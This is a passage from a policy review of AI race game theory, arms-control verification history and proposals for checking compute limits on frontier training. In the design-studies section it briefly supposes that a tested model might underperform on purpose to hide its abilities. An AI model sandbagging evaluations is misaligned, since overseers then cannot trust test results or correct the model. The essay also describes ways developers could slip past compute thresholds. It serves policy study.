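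A "pause" in this model is milder than the ban campaigners want, because a paused state can still win, only more slowly. The paper also acknowledges that it treats the race as a single choice by two unified states that agree on C. It argues that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of concern, but a declaration is easy to sign and does not show whether a government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good.

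### When everyone shares the catastrophe

In the model that Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. Two states are close to being able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first state to deploy gains V and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose D. The expected payoffs are:

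- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. It suffers the same loss from a catastrophe, D, whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. It deploys whenever πV is greater than I, where π is the chance that deployment is safe, V is the prize and I is the deployment cost. As an example with invented numbers, suppose π is 80% and I is 1. Each state will then race to deploy once the prize is worth 1.25, but deployment is worth its risks only when the prize reaches 6.25 if D is 20, or 26.25 if D is 100. Tan calls the range between the point where states race and the point where deployment is worth its risks the "suicide region". In this region, states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, and a worse catastrophe makes the region wider.

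The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that waiting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. He also contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. States in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while those in Tan's model are already in its final stage.

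Tan's mathematics is compatible with that of Roussel and colleagues, who also find that a unilateral pause barely reduces the danger. They disagree about whether a mutual pause is still possible. Roussel and colleagues would expect a serious but survivable AI accident to raise C and make a mutual pause more likely, while Tan would expect the race to continue because the prize would be as large as before.

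In Tan's formula, a state that believes it is safer than its rival has another reason to deploy first, worth D multiplied by the difference in their chances of safety. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to win. One country's safety law also has some influence abroad, because if it makes that country's developers visibly safer, the rival has less to fear from coming second. But the law also strengthens that country's own reason to deploy first, because it becomes more confident that it should be the one to win.

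Tan considers two remedies. The first is for a regulator to require whoever deploys a system to put up a deposit in advance, and to forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to remove the suicide region completely, which nobody could pay if D were global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. A single government could demand the deposit only from developers within its reach. The second remedy is to share the prize. With a D of 20 in the example above, the follower would need about 44% of the prize. Tan adds that monitoring would calm the race while neither side was close to AGI, but could set off a sprint once one side saw that the other was about to finish.

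### Promises and threats

A leading state that promises to share the prize, or not to abuse its power, may later be strong enough to break its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the paper's model, only the state itself knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and its rival must decide whether to attack before the state becomes dominant.

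Spending money to show good intentions fails in this model. If dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive state and the gesture costs 3, the state will make the gesture, avoid being attacked and gain dominance later. A promise works if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the value of dominance, which is 10 in this example. Such penalties are hard to find, because a dominant state has little to fear from other countries and its voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary. The government may also change its aims or be voted out.

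Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, such as diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave, and perhaps placing assets in escrow. They are more hopeful when the rival doubts that AI could bring dominance, since a little reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. An ordinary safety law requires less trust, because the rival only has to believe that testing will continue for now, but the same reasoning applies. The rival can infer little about a government's intentions from a safety institute's budget, and more from a law that courts enforce and that is hard to repeal.

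Threats can deter states from racing even when they don't trust each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence by sabotage. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that successful sabotage reduces the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 1. Racing alone then has a lower expected payoff than mutual restraint if the chance of successful sabotage exceeds one in four.

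Patell and Guest describe wide disagreement about how likely such preventive attacks are, and place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme. They also object that Hendrycks and Khoja, who later claimed that states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence, ignore the possibility of deliberately building that trust. Katzke and Futerman, writing before the proposal appeared, treated the same threat as one of the main dangers of a race. A government might order a limited strike, mistakenly believing that the war would stay limited. Better security could make a strike more likely, since a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.

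The threat is also less credible the less a state fears its rival's AI. If James Fearon is right that even AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike on a nuclear power, a state has much less reason to risk war to stop a rival from building it. And because a state would be sabotaged for getting ahead, however careful it is, the threat gives governments no particular reason to test their models.

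### An experiment with people

All these models assume that players weigh their payoffs correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behaved in such a race. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which took them one step forward, and unsafe development, which took them one and a half.

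Unsafe play also paid more immediately. Each player earned 2 units if both played unsafe and 1 if both played safe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

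The race lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who always play safe expect 59 units each, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who always play unsafe average 68 each (50 + 18) if they keep their earnings, so they expect 68(1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. The two pairs expect the same amount when p is 9/68, or about 13%. At a maximum risk of 10%, both players do better if both play unsafe, and expect about 61 units each. At 60% unsafe play brings them only about 27 each, and at 90% about 7.

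For players who stick to one kind of play throughout, the 60% version is almost exactly the trust dilemma from the start of this section. Safe play pays if the opponent is at least 68% likely to play safe too. In the 90% version, a 3% chance is enough. (Players who switch have other options, such as one unsafe move to take the lead and safe moves from then on.)

From the second round on, participants in both the 60% and the 90% groups played unsafe 56% of the time. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that play would be safer at 90% and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

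The 10% group played unsafe somewhat more often, 64% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. The lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe play were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. But two people who both like unsafe play will produce this pattern even if neither is reacting to the other. In an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

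The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, rests on weaker evidence. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, which leaves out how the player began the race, the rise was about a quarter and could more easily be chance (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment does not establish that falling behind tempts people to take risks, though this is plausible.

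The tendency to copy an opponent matters more for a country that hopes to lead by example. If it is real, both restraint and recklessness can spread from one player to another. However, the participants saw their opponent's move, score, risk and position after every round, which is far more than governments know about each other's laboratories. A player who lost the race also escaped the danger, whereas a country that loses an AI race may suffer the catastrophe too.

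### AI models and wargames

AI models can play these games too, and their choices may matter as armed forces and companies start to use them. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios, each based on one of six classic games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits.

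Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers counted how often the pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. Pairs reached it in 61% of cases overall, 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. Theory predicts more cooperation in the stag hunt, but several models cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 reached the best joint outcome in 59% of prisoner's dilemmas and only 31% of stag hunts. Gemini 3 Flash was closer to the theory, reaching it in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of stag hunts. All the models tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the differences between them matter more than the exact scores.

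The models' choices also depended on how the researchers presented the problem. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories for the prisoner's dilemma and for chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way, the best joint outcome became about 11 percentage points less common on average. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, the models chose mutual defection, the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, about 91% of the time. An official who gives a model a payoff table may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the same situation in words.

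Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the results by adding institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Promises sometimes made outcomes worse. In the game of chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the players could exchange messages and to 38% when they could sign contracts, because models that predicted the other side would give way often kept going. Similarly, a state that announces restraint could encourage a rival to press ahead if the rival sees a chance to exploit it. The mediator's success is harder to apply to governments, because the researchers told the models that they could trust the mediator.

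In tabletop exercises, teams of people play governments and companies and negotiate with each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes one such exercise. According to Katzke and Futerman, the runners-up in it regularly went to war, because states outside the leader's alliance could see the leader's AI as a threat to their existence. The result is useful evidence of how people may react once they believe a rival is about to become dominant. It can't show whether AI would bring dominance, because the designers decide that in advance.

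### What the games cannot show about governments

The two games at the start of this section differ in whether racing alone is worth 5 or 3, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth for Washington or Beijing. A government may not have one settled view of what racing alone is worth. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election every four years may care more about the next vote than about the country's long-term interest. A country's AI companies also have their own interests, and in the United States they make most of the decisions about what to build.

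Even if the payoffs were known, they would not determine which of a trust dilemma's two equilibria the players will reach. That depends on what each player expects of the other. In real rivalries, those expectations come from decades of dealings, intelligence reports and domestic politics. Experiment participants who meet as strangers online for 20 minutes have none of this history. They can lose only a bonus of a few pounds, while a head of government risks other people's lives and answers to generals, ministers and voters.

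Governments can also change the game during play. They can agree on inspections, offer trade in return for restraint or, as Jervis advised, break a large decision into small steps. Most of the models above leave out these options or treat them as fixed. They also tend to fix in advance what the players can see. In the trust dilemma, B had to be two-thirds sure that A's developers were obeying A's law. Whether China could ever be that sure about American developers depends on what its inspectors, satellites and spies could find out.

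## The historical record: what arms control could and could not verify

Rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016 and rivals that cut back together could often keep the same balance of power for less. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state can prove it is keeping an agreement by letting its rival inspect, but argues that states often refuse because access that would expose cheating may also help the inspecting state win a war. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating without endangering the monitored side, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

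### Deals that rely on spies and satellites

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to prevent it. A offers B a better settlement of their disputes in return for not arming, and withdraws the offer if it catches B cheating. If B admits no inspectors, A has to rely on its own intelligence. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols mean:

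- δ: how much a state values the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1
- λ: the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds
- τ: the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- k: what one period's attempt costs B
- W: what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons
- V: what B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses
- S: what the two states together gain from the deal compared with its collapse, which is also the most that A can offer B as a reward

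The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. A finds out if it detects the attempt or if B succeeds and reveals its new strength.

Suppose δ is 0.9, k is 0.1, S is 2 and W − V is 5. If λ is 0.2, a deal requires τ to be at least 0.31. If λ is 0.4, τ must be at least 0.91, so doubling the speed of arming roughly triples the detection rate that A needs. This comparison holds the other values fixed, which is reasonable if A would respond to the deal's collapse with war or an arms race. If A would instead tolerate B's arming, S and V would also depend on λ.

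With these numbers, even certain detection is not enough once λ exceeds about 0.42, because B is too likely to finish before A can react. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that A can always respond quickly. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but less safe for AI, because a training run may take only weeks or months and B has the model when the run ends.

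The gain from cheating matters as well as its speed. One secret nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much more if the agreed limit is zero than if it is a hundred, so a complete ban needs closer monitoring.

### Letting inspectors in

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors. But they may also learn where B keeps its forces or how to reach its leaders. For the deal to survive, A must prefer keeping it to using this information in a conflict, and B must prefer keeping it to expelling the inspectors and arming openly. Both can be satisfied only if

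1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is what A could expect from a conflict after its inspectors have been inside B, and 1/(1 − δ) is the total value of everything the two states are bargaining over, which is 10 in the example. If V is 1, then W is 6, and A can expect 7 from a conflict without inspectors. The deal holds as long as inspections raise that 7 to no more than about 8.1 when λ is 0.2, or about 7.1 when λ is 0.4. Faster arming therefore means that A has to see more, but B can reveal much less before the deal fails.

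How much inspectors learn depends on what else is at the sites they visit. Plants that produce material for nuclear bombs are large, few and often civilian. A state can turn the material into a weapon at many military bases, where inspectors would also see much that is unrelated to nuclear weapons. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran therefore let inspectors closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a weakness, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran might have refused a deal with full access.

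### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq repeatedly obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. The inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

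Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted the inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. They make a good case that Iraq obstructed the inspections out of fear for the regime's survival. It is less clear that full access would have prevented the war, because Washington wanted to remove Saddam as well as disarm Iraq.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) had no inspections and did not need them, because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Armies and air forces were much harder to limit, because conscription let a country expand its army quickly and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers.

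Inspections could have helped with these forces, as they had in defeated Germany. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The naval limits held down spending on large warships for over a decade, while competition in other weapons continued. Political changes in Germany and Japan then ended the limits.

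The Cold War provides a closer comparison, because the superpowers failed to agree on one proposal and later agreed on a similar one. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections on each side's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately disliked them too. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers without inspections. Spy satellites could by then count silos, though not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited what the satellites could see. The 1964 proposal may also have failed because the Soviet Union had fewer weapons at the time, and a freeze would have kept it behind.

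The INF Treaty of 1987 banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could miss their mobile launchers, so each side needed inspectors. The United States first demanded "anytime, anywhere" access, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. One Soviet factory made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the permitted missile's design.

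Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections, concluding that their armed forces opposed them largely to hide waste and incompetence. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, take this as evidence that governments can revise their view of how much secrecy they need. They add that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while Soviet violations of earlier agreements, including a prohibited radar at Krasnoyarsk, were still unresolved. Past Soviet cheating, which Dodge and Hochberg cite against AI arms control, therefore did not rule out a later agreement with strict inspections.

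### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

Some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two dimensions. The first is distinguishability, which here means how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Jervis had applied the idea to attack and defence. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are more likely to come across unrelated secrets.

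Long-range missiles became a favourable case on both dimensions. By the 1970s the superpowers kept them in underground silos at isolated sites, which looked very different from the launch pads of their civilian space programmes, and large rockets had few other uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change did much to make SALT I possible, while Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites. The two explanations are compatible, because better satellite images are more useful when military sites are easy to tell apart from civilian ones.

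Biotechnology is unfavourable on both dimensions. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no standing system of verification, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous weapons programme despite it. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, notes that outsiders could not explain an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk until relations with Moscow improved. Remote sensors could not show what was happening inside a laboratory.

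Even after the discovery of the Soviet programme, the United States opposed stronger inspections in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. Later talks on verification ran into disputes over export controls and commercial secrecy as well as technological obstacles.

Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", and they place drones and cyber weapons in it too. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found there. Satellites entered the dead zone in the 1970s. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons later that decade, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

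Nuclear technology has been easier to control. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders need to inspect it. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. States could therefore admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency without revealing much else.

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places the data centres that train frontier AI somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily they can be verified. He points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large industrial site that needs a great deal of power and cooling, and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. But one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking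 the size of a training run might want to see the chip inventory, the network traffic and the workload itself, which could reveal how a leading laboratory works and how fast the country could mobilise its computing power for a war.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic and expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They are mainly concerned with military AI systems, which inspectors might not be able to recognise without examining the software, while Daley discusses the buildings where companies train models. Inspectors could probably use some methods from nuclear inspections to check a rule on large training runs, but a rule on the military use of finished models would have most of the problems of biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict harmful behaviour instead of the technology itself, but they admit that a state could then respond only after the harm had occurred.

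### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests began after the Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) reports that a moratorium took hold seven months later, after many hurried tests, and lasted nearly three years without a treaty. This is a useful precedent for countries that hope to lead by example, although the Soviet offer was conditional. The moratorium was also fragile. American military leaders wanted to resume testing even before the Soviet Union did so in September 1961.

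A permanent test ban would have needed some way to check for underground explosions, because seismographs could not always tell them from earthquakes. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", but a year later it was again willing to accept two or three.

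By then the two sides disagreed even about what the United States had proposed. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that Dean had said eight to ten. He also promised not to use inspections to gather other information about the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev had no way to make sure the United States kept this promise.

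In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. In April a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a Western compromise, thought to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. But in July Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, a ban on which would have needed inspectors, and the United States began preparing for larger underground tests that same month.

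Daley describes the figures of three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not scientific results. He draws on the work of Nancy Gallagher, who studied test-ban talks from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. In *The Politics of Verification*, she examines why disputes over verification arise and persist. Scientists can measure how small an explosion their instruments detect and how often those instruments raise a false alarm, but deciding what remaining risk is acceptable, and therefore what counts as "adequate" verification, is a political judgement.

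That leaves room for people to use technical doubts for political ends. For example, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions in which this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. *The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article that shares its title with Gallagher's book, concludes that opponents exaggerated such uncertainties so that testing could continue. It attributes the lack of further limits mainly to several American administrations' unwillingness to face the underlying policy question, rather than to the difficulty of verifying a ban.

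Coe and Vaynman disagree with this emphasis on domestic politics. They argue that if inspections revealed no other secrets, governments could accept whatever level of monitoring their most suspicious politicians demanded. This is a good answer to people who oppose a deal because they fear cheating, but not to those who want the weapons, since no inspection would satisfy them. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. A demand for strict verification may therefore be a way to avoid an agreement, and the same could be true of AI.

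Scientists from rival countries can reduce technical disagreement before their governments agree on anything else. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group's joint testing helped produce a credible way to verify a ban, but it could not create the political will for one. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

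### Whether the problems feed one another

Daley argues that for AI these old problems form a loop. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold and let monitors check it. Fear of espionage leads each country to restrict what the monitors see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter verification. That requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

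AI could make this worse because it makes monitoring data more revealing. A series of simple reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, power consumption data and job advertisements. The rival could also store the data and analyse them later with better models. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

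The historical record gives this argument mixed support. In the test-ban talks, fear of espionage and doubts about cheating did reinforce each other. But the American demand fell from 20 inspections to seven, and perhaps to about four, so the two problems did not keep driving the sides further apart. In the INF talks, this cycle ran in reverse: the United States asked for less access and found a sensor that revealed less, while Soviet leaders decided they had less to hide. Daley shows that a vicious circle is possible, but he does not estimate how strongly each problem worsens the next.

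Coe and Vaynman's model also suggests a limit to Daley's claim about better monitoring. Information endangers a deal only if a rival could not learn it any other way. If American analysts can already work out a Chinese laboratory's schedule from satellite images and power use, China gives away less by reporting it, and the United States may need fewer inspections. Satellites helped SALT I in this way. Daley's concern is more convincing for data that a rival could not otherwise obtain, such as a continuous record of what each chip is doing. A government that hands over such a record cannot know what a future AI system will be able to infer from it.

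Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals compliance and as little else as possible, and to let the monitored country check what the monitors have collected and kept. The INF sensor is a modest precedent, since inspectors used it to settle only one question about a physical object. He also wants rivals to begin joint tests before their negotiating positions harden, and to run them in much shorter cycles than the nuclear scientists did. He expects these measures only to slow the loop.

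Daley's whole argument assumes that the United States and China would both value advance warning of each other's progress. A government that expects a lasting lead has little reason to give such warning, and Daley accepts that verification cannot create a common interest.

### From weapons to software

The historical record is most useful for judging rules on large physical things that take a long time to build, which include frontier data centres but not trained models. INF inspectors could watch the other side destroy a missile and know that it was gone, but if a company deletes a model's weights in front of inspectors, there may be another copy elsewhere. Monitoring therefore has to detect a prohibited training run before it finishes, whereas an inspector who found an illegal missile a year late could still have it destroyed.

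A fixed compute threshold gradually allows more dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. By contrast, the 1922 limit on the size of battleship guns still restricted much the same thing ten years later. Developers can also improve a finished model without a new training run by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A limit on training runs would leave both routes open, just as the 1963 treaty left underground testing open.

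There are few direct precedents for controlling an ingredient as widely used as computing power. Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They say most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone and that no international agreement limits them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence that verification would have failed.

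Arms control also dealt mostly with government-owned weapons, not with private companies. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that frontier AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites in open societies, where outsiders already know much. American laboratories have this advantage as long as their data centres do not also hold military secrets.

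An AI agreement might need many more parties than SALT I or the INF Treaty, since any country with enough chips could host a training run. AMC Insights (2026), an analysis from Uppsala University, finds that agreements among many states have had weaker verification than agreements between two, even for equally dangerous weapons. This may be partly because the strictest agreements were between superpowers with unusually strong reasons to watch each other.

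A government that checks only its own developers avoids much of this trouble. It is not giving military secrets to a rival, so it can demand far more access than any foreign inspector could. But its law can reassure a rival only if the rival can see that developers are obeying it. The government therefore has a reason to include limits that outsiders can observe, as the naval powers did with battleships. Outsiders could use satellites to check a limit on the size of data centres, but would find it harder to check a duty to test models for dangerous abilities, even if the tests would do more to prevent an accident.

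## Design studies: how compliance with AI rules could be checked, and why software makes it hard

The naval powers and the superpowers limited objects that their rivals could count using spies or satellites. Rules on frontier AI usually concern software, and an inspector may learn little about it even from inside the server room.

Model weights are easy to copy, so inspectors who see one copy deleted can't be sure there are no others. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice. But a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

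Reading the file doesn't help much either, because it contains billions or even trillions of numbers and nobody can work out from them everything the model can do. The inspector has to test the model, and tests are better at proving that an ability exists than that it doesn't. A laboratory can show that its model finds software flaws by letting it find some. If the model finds none, it may lack the skill, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may be underperforming on purpose. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a similar problem for states, which can show what they are doing at a declared site but can hardly prove that they are doing nothing anywhere else.

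Inspecting the chips also reveals little, because the same chips can train a prohibited model or run a permitted one for customers. Harack and colleagues add that it is very difficult to tell reliably from data on a cluster's hardware use what kind of work it is doing, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

### Why the proposals check compute

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to make a model, and compute is the only one of the three that takes up space and needs a power supply. The supply chain for advanced chips is also narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, another, TSMC, fabricates almost all of these chips, and three firms make the special memory the chips need.

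A training run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, on chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice. With 30,000 chips, the run would last about 96 days. Those chips would cost close to $1 billion at 2025 prices and draw roughly 30 megawatts.

Compute is also finite. If a country has a million chips and can show what 950,000 of them are doing, only 50,000 are available for anything secret. Inspectors can't do a similar calculation for ideas or data.

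### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

A fixed threshold weakens as developers get more ability from the same computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 30,000 chips this year would take 10,000 next year, about 3,300 the year after and about 370 after four years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

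Ansari estimates that the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, many of them unremarkable by then. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and some researchers want to raise that figure to 10^26. This would exempt ordinary models, but also some that are more capable.

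Two models from 2025 already show the difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both below the EU's threshold. They are also reasoning models, which gain ability from extra computation during inference, and Ansari finds almost no published designs for governing this use of computation.

Developers can also get a capable model by fine-tuning, or further training, a finished one, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A developer could also train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one that stays below. If a regime checks only the models on sale, the large one might never be detected.

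A developer may also divide a run among several sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. These models are small by frontier standards, and nobody knows whether the method can keep up with the largest clusters. But a developer can also avoid notice by renting from several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that the run behind BLOOM, an older open model, could have passed for 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations.

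Any threshold therefore needs regular revision, and some models below it need testing too. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which efficiency improves quickly and training across many sites works almost as well as training at one. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### One declared run, from inventory to response

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs. Suppose it covers every run above 10^25 operations and also requires tests for dangerous abilities, and that an American developer plans the 96-day run described above.

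Checking starts with locating the chips, the first of three policy goals in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Inspectors could visit the site, count the 30,000 chips and install cameras to check that none leaves. This requires permission but no new technology. Alternatively, the chips could report where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari rates this method as nearly ready and cites an estimate that setting it up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. But anyone who extracted the key from a chip could send its replies from somewhere else.

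The developer then declares its code, its data and how much computation it expects to use. It doesn't want Chinese inspectors to read the files, so it gives them a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the files that doesn't reveal their contents. If the developer later produces different files, their string won't match the original. A declaration still proves little by itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own compute figures.

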